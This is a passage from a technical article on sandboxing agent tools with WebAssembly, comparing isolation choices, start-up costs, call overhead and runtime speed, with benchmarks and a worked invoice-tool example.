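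| Likely attacker | The publisher of an installed tool | Anyone who can open an account |
| Attacker's opportunity | Whenever the agent calls the tool | Repeated runs, often at a time of the attacker's choice |
| Minimum separation | One process for tools, without secrets | One process per customer, with keys elsewhere |
| For valuable data | A separate virtual machine | Separate virtual machines and cores, or separate computers |

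On a laptop, the first two steps and regular updates are probably enough, because a hostile publisher has easier options than exploiting timing or speculative execution, such as misusing the tool's permissions or exploiting an unpatched flaw in the runtime. The invoice tool can run in its own process with a coarse clock, while the agent keeps its keys and conversation in another process.

A service should assume that some of its customers are attackers who will try many times. Detection adds a layer of defense but doesn't justify running unrelated customers in one process. If the service cannot afford a virtual machine for every customer, it can at least group customers by trust, as Cloudflare does by keeping free accounts out of the processes that serve its enterprise customers.

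## Measuring speed and start-up time

Running tools in a separate process and giving each call a new instance both take time. Removing these protections would hardly speed up most agents, because they wait far longer for the model than for the sandbox. A tool that calculates for minutes is an exception. To find out which case applies, the developer has to measure five sources of delay separately.

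| Cost | When the host pays it | How to measure it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Once per version of the tool, if the host keeps the result | Compile the finished binary with caching off |
| Creating an instance | On every call, if each call gets a new instance | Create and discard instances without calling them |
| Running code | Whenever the guest calculates | Load the data first, then compare with a native build of the same source |
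| Crossing a boundary | On every call to the host or another component | Call an empty function a million times |
| Starting an interpreter | Once per Python or JavaScript session | Run an empty script, then one that only imports packages |

These lines measure the first two costs for the invoice tool:

```rust
let start = Instant::now();
let tool = Component::from_file(&engine, "invoice.wasm")?;
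println!("compile: {:?}", start.elapsed());

let ready = linker.instantiate_pre(&tool)?;
let start = Instant::now();
for _ in 0..1000 {
    let mut store = Store::new(&engine, Host::new()?);
    ready.instantiate(&mut store)?;
}
println!("instance: {:?}", start.elapsed() / 1000);
```

The loop also counts the time to discard each instance, which the host has to do on every call too. *Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that creating an instance in Wasmtime takes 5 microseconds. According to Crichton, one of Wasmtime's main developers, the largest part of this time is a system call that manages the instance's memory.

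Settings can affect measured speed more than the choice of runtime. *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026* (2026), which compares nine runtimes, first tested WasmEdge with its default options and got an extremely slow result because the new version ran the compiled module in its interpreter. With the right option, WasmEdge took 1.74 times as long as native code.

Measurements also go out of date. In a July 2025 Bytecode Alliance discussion, developers reported that one change to Wasmtime had made empty calls from host to guest take 120% to 150% longer. Wasmtime's own benchmark suite did not cover components when *bench-api* (Fitzgerald, 2026) proposed adding them. Developers should therefore repeat their measurements after each runtime upgrade.

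### A budget for 100 calls

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) measured complete calls in a system for AI workflows. Each step of a workflow is a small WebAssembly module that returns a description of an action, such as a web request, and the host decides whether to carry it out. The main modules were 121 to 133 KB and ran in Wasmtime on an Apple computer.

A call took about 5.5 milliseconds when the host recompiled the module each time, and 0.26 to 0.40 milliseconds when it kept the compiled code. The shorter time includes loading the compiled code, creating an instance, converting the data to and from JSON, and running the function. Creating an instance takes only microseconds and the JSON conversion took at most 38 microseconds in the tests, so most of the time was probably spent loading the compiled code and in the library that connects Wasmtime to Elixir,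 the host's language. A Rust host that keeps the compiled tool in memory should be faster.

McCann's figure of about 0.5 milliseconds for creating an instance from cached code is inconsistent with the rest of the paper, because complete calls that include this step take less time. Adding up the times for the parts and comparing the total with the time for a complete call is a quick way to catch such errors.

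McCann compares these times with a typical model call of about 800 milliseconds, a figure the study assumes instead of measuring. On that assumption, 100 calls to the invoice tool add the following:

| | Compiled code cached | Recompiled for each call |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox time for 100 calls | 40 ms | 550 ms |
| Share of the total if the model decides on each call (80 s) | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Share of the total if the model decides once (0.8 s) | 5% | 41% |

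In an ordinary agent, the model decides on each call, so nobody would notice the sandbox's start-up time even without a cache. A fast start matters when one decision leads to many calls, as when a model writes a script that processes every invoice in a folder. It also matters on a server that creates a new instance for each of thousands of requests per second.

The cache matters more for the invoice tool than these figures suggest, because the tool's PDF library makes it larger than McCann's modules. If compile time grows in proportion to size, a 3 MB component takes about 120 milliseconds, or 12 seconds over 100 calls if the host compiles it each time. Wasmtime can compile functions in parallel, so a machine with several cores may take less time. Wassette avoids the problem by compiling components at load time. A host that stores compiled code on disk must keep it where no guest can write,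 because the runtime does not validate machine code before loading it.

Fast instance creation also means that isolation adds little time. Giving the PDF parser a new instance for each of 100 invoices adds about half a millisecond in total. A busy web server can gain more by reusing instances. wasmCloud's *WASI WebGPU Demo, Train Release Model, HTTP Reuse & NATS Interface Proposal* (2026) reports five times the throughput in small benchmarks from Wasmtime's support for reuse between web requests. But reuse removes the separation between requests, so a host should reuse an instance only for the same user.

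### Why other agent sandboxes start slowly

Many agents run Python in containers, where starting the sandbox is often the smaller part of the delay. *READIE* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the delay to the packages and data that the code needs. In one test, a gVisor-type container took 17.4 seconds to be ready to run code. Its image contained three large packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) that were not yet on the machine, and downloading and unpacking them took 15 of those seconds.

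Having the packages on disk avoids the download, but Python still has to import each package by loading and running its code. Importing one of the three packages took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds from source and 1.0 to 2.8 seconds from precompiled bytecode. Restoring a snapshot of a sandbox that had already imported the package took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

A host cannot simply prepare one snapshot per script, because it does not know what the model will write. In 31% of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Readie therefore keeps a small set of snapshots with different combinations of packages, and chooses the one with the shortest expected start-up time:

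start-up time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB + import time of missing packages

A 32 MB snapshot with pandas and three other common packages starts in about 0.42 seconds. If the script also needs the plotting package seaborn, which takes 0.3 seconds to import, the total is about 0.72 seconds. Including seaborn in a larger snapshot would save the import time but slow down every script that does not use seaborn.

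With 33 snapshots, Readie took an average of 0.77 seconds to start a script, compared with about 4.9 seconds for a single large image containing nearly all the packages. On scripts from a different source, its average rose to 1.86 seconds. Sivaraman and colleagues also replayed the code from 1,084 agent tasks. Readie cut total start-up time from 1.23 hours to 0.14, and the whole replay from 4.40 hours to 3.35, saving about 3.5 seconds per task. The replay left out the time spent running the model, so a user would see a smaller relative improvement.

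WebAssembly can remove most of the fixed 0.32 seconds, but it doesn't reduce import time. A Python script in Pyodide still has to load pandas, and it runs the import code more slowly than native Python would. The invoice tool avoids this problem because its PDF library is compiled into the component. For Python, the best remedy in both kinds of sandbox is to do the imports in advance and save the result.

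### Calls between components

Narayan and colleagues measured about 30 nanoseconds for a call from a guest to its host in Wasmtime, before the host function does any work. A call between two components in one process can take even less time. wasmCloud's *In-Process Component Calls & the Wasm Component Model* (2025) reports single-digit nanoseconds, compared with hundreds of microseconds when the same components exchanged messages through a network service.

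The asynchronous features of WASI 0.3 slowed these calls. Gregory reports an overhead of about 3.5 times on synchronous calls between components, based on Fitzgerald's measurements. Under the new rules, each call between components starts a task, and the runtime must record which task started it. Wasmtime did this by calling a host function, even when neither component used anything asynchronous. The compiler cannot remove this call, so the overhead remained even for a function that did nothing.

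In a March 2026 Bytecode Alliance discussion, a user reported that empty calls took 50 to 100 times as long in Wasmtime 43 with these features on. This slowdown is much larger than 3.5 times, probably because an empty function does no other work that would make the overhead proportionally smaller. If an empty call took 3 nanoseconds before, it would now take 150 to 300.

The invoice tool calls its parser once per invoice, so even at 300 nanoseconds per call, 100 invoices would add a negligible 30 microseconds. But if the interface passed an 80,000-byte invoice one byte at a time, the calls would add 24 milliseconds per invoice, or 2.4 seconds for 100 invoices. Interfaces between components should therefore pass whole files or large blocks.

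Crichton has described a fix in which Wasmtime would create a small task record on the stack, which takes only a few instructions, and build the full record only if the called component needs it, for example to start another task. If the compiler also copies a short function into its caller, it can determine that nothing reads the record and remove it completely. Fallin, another Wasmtime developer, objected that a compiler cannot prove this for arbitrary code, and Crichton agreed that complete removal works only for functions copied in this way.

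The developers planned this work for after the release of WASI 0.3. Wasmtime's source code now includes a check that skips the record when leaving it out would not affect anything the call can reach, so at least part of the fix is in place. Meanwhile, a host that runs only synchronous components can turn off Wasmtime's `concurrency_support` setting.

### Running speed compared with native code

Early measurements used small numerical programs, nearly all of which ran within twice their native time. *Not So Fast* (Jangda and colleagues, 2019) tested larger applications from the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set for comparing processors and compilers. On average, these applications took 1.55 times as long as native code in Chrome and 1.45 times as long in Firefox. The worst case took 2.5 times as long. According to the summary in *VM Matters* (2020), the compiled WebAssembly contained more memory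 accesses and branches than the native programs.

Later runtimes outside the browser vary widely in speed. Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, compared several on seven SPEC programs, using two ARM64 machines. All the runtimes compiled the programs in advance and used guard pages instead of explicit bounds checks.

| System | Extra running time, cloud server | Extra running time, Apple M1 |
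|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime 16 | 47% | 67% |
| Wasm2c | 41% | 38% |
| WAMR | 22% | 18% |
| Lightweight Fault Isolation | 7% | 6% |

Wasm2c translates WebAssembly into C, which an ordinary C compiler turns into machine code. WAMR's compiled mode uses LLVM, which optimises more thoroughly than Wasmtime's Cranelift. But Yedidia puts LLVM at more than 2 million lines of code and Cranelift at 200,000, so WAMR's speed comes with a much larger trusted computing base. In the October 2026 tests by Vandenberghe and colleagues, WAMR took 24% longer than native code on ordinary Linux, which is close to its result here.

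The newest broad comparison tested libsodium, a cryptography library, on an x86-64 processor. Wasmtime's running time fell from 2.67 times native in 2024 to 2.54 in 2025 and 2.41 in 2026. These ratios are higher than the SPEC results partly because cryptography multiplies very large numbers. A processor can multiply two 64-bit numbers and return all 128 bits, but standard WebAssembly keeps only the lower 64, so the program needs several smaller multiplications. With new wide-arithmetic instructions that return the full result, Wasmtime's ratio fell to 1.46. The native build could also use every instruction of the test machine, which put portable WebAssembly at a disadvantage.

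Interpreters slow down more when compiled to WebAssembly. wingolog's *the value of a performance oracle* (2026) compares two versions of one interpreter against hand-written machine code. In Wasmtime, they took 4.3 and 6.5 times as long as the machine code. The version that was slower in Wasmtime was faster natively, so a design that speeds up a native interpreter can slow it down under Wasmtime. A Python loop in WebAssembly has a similar slowdown on top of Python's usual slowness, although the exact ratio will differ.

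A runtime that interprets WebAssembly can be slower still. In *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2025), the Wasm3 interpreter took 11 times as long as native code to sort 100 numbers on a microcontroller.

### Cheaper confinement

Some of the remaining overhead comes from keeping each memory access inside the sandbox. On x86-64, compiled WebAssembly often needs one instruction to calculate a 32-bit position and another to add the memory's base address and load the data. Segue, a technique from *Segue & ColorGuard*, stores the base address in a segment register, a remnant of the segmentation hardware that Native Client relied on. One instruction can then do both steps, and this frees an ordinary register for other values.

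In Wasm2c, Segue removed 44.7% of the overhead on a set of SPEC programs. Firefox uses WebAssembly to sandbox a font library, and a page that took 264 milliseconds to render without the sandbox took 356 with it. Segue reduced the sandboxed time to 287 milliseconds. In WAMR, however, Segue made two small benchmarks 36% and 49% slower because the compiler no longer recognised memory accesses that it could combine. Applying Segue only to reads avoided the slowdowns.

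ColorGuard, the other technique, fills the unused addresses between guests with other guests' memories, each under a different memory protection key. In a test with 408 MB memories, it raised the maximum number in one process from 14,582 to 218,716, though few agent hosts need that many. It also made each crossing between guest and host take about 20 nanoseconds longer.

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) returns to sandboxing native code directly. It masks addresses much as the 1993 scheme did, but on ARM64 the processor can often do this as part of the memory access, with no added overhead. Like Native Client, LFI checks the finished machine code with a small verifier.

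LFI is now part of LLVM, and according to LLVM's documentation, nearly all existing C and C++ libraries need only recompiling, including those with assembly code. On x86-64, a technique based on Segue cut LFI's overhead from about 15% to 7%, according to slides published by LLVM (2025). For an established PDF library, LFI could therefore be faster and easier to adopt than WebAssembly. But each LFI program runs on only one type of processor and makes ordinary system calls instead of declaring typed imports. The host would have to filter those calls itself, and a reviewer could not check a list of imports to see what the tool might access.

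### A tool that calculates for a minute

Suppose a company keeps ten years of invoices in an encrypted archive, and a tool has to decrypt them and check their digital signatures. A native program needs 60 seconds of processor time. If the work resembles the libsodium benchmarks, the 2026 runtimes would need:

| How the tool runs | Time relative to native | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Native code | 1 | 60 s |
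| Wasmer, wide arithmetic | 1.33 | 80 s |
| Wasmtime, wide arithmetic | 1.46 | 88 s |
| WAMR, compiled | 1.57 | 94 s |
| Wasmtime, standard WebAssembly | 2.41 | 145 s |
| wazero | 4.72 | 283 s |
| Node.js | 7.95 | 477 s |

The model call that starts this work takes less than a second and creating the instance takes microseconds, so neither affects the choice. Rebuilding the tool with wide arithmetic saves 57 seconds in Wasmtime, more than any improvement to start-up could. For work that takes about 0.6 seconds or more natively, standard WebAssembly adds more time than an 800-millisecond model call takes.

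gVisor or a microVM would run the calculation at close to native speed. gVisor is slow at system calls, however. Yedidia measured 12 microseconds for the simplest one, compared with 0.16 on ordinary Linux, so a tool that made a million small file requests would spend an extra 12 seconds on them. The archive tool can avoid this by reading the files in large blocks.

If the check runs overnight, Wasmtime with wide arithmetic is the better choice, because an extra 28 seconds matters little and the tool keeps its narrow permissions. If a user is waiting for the answer, the native program in gVisor is worth the extra setup. A host function could also do the cryptography, but a flaw in that function would put the host at risk.
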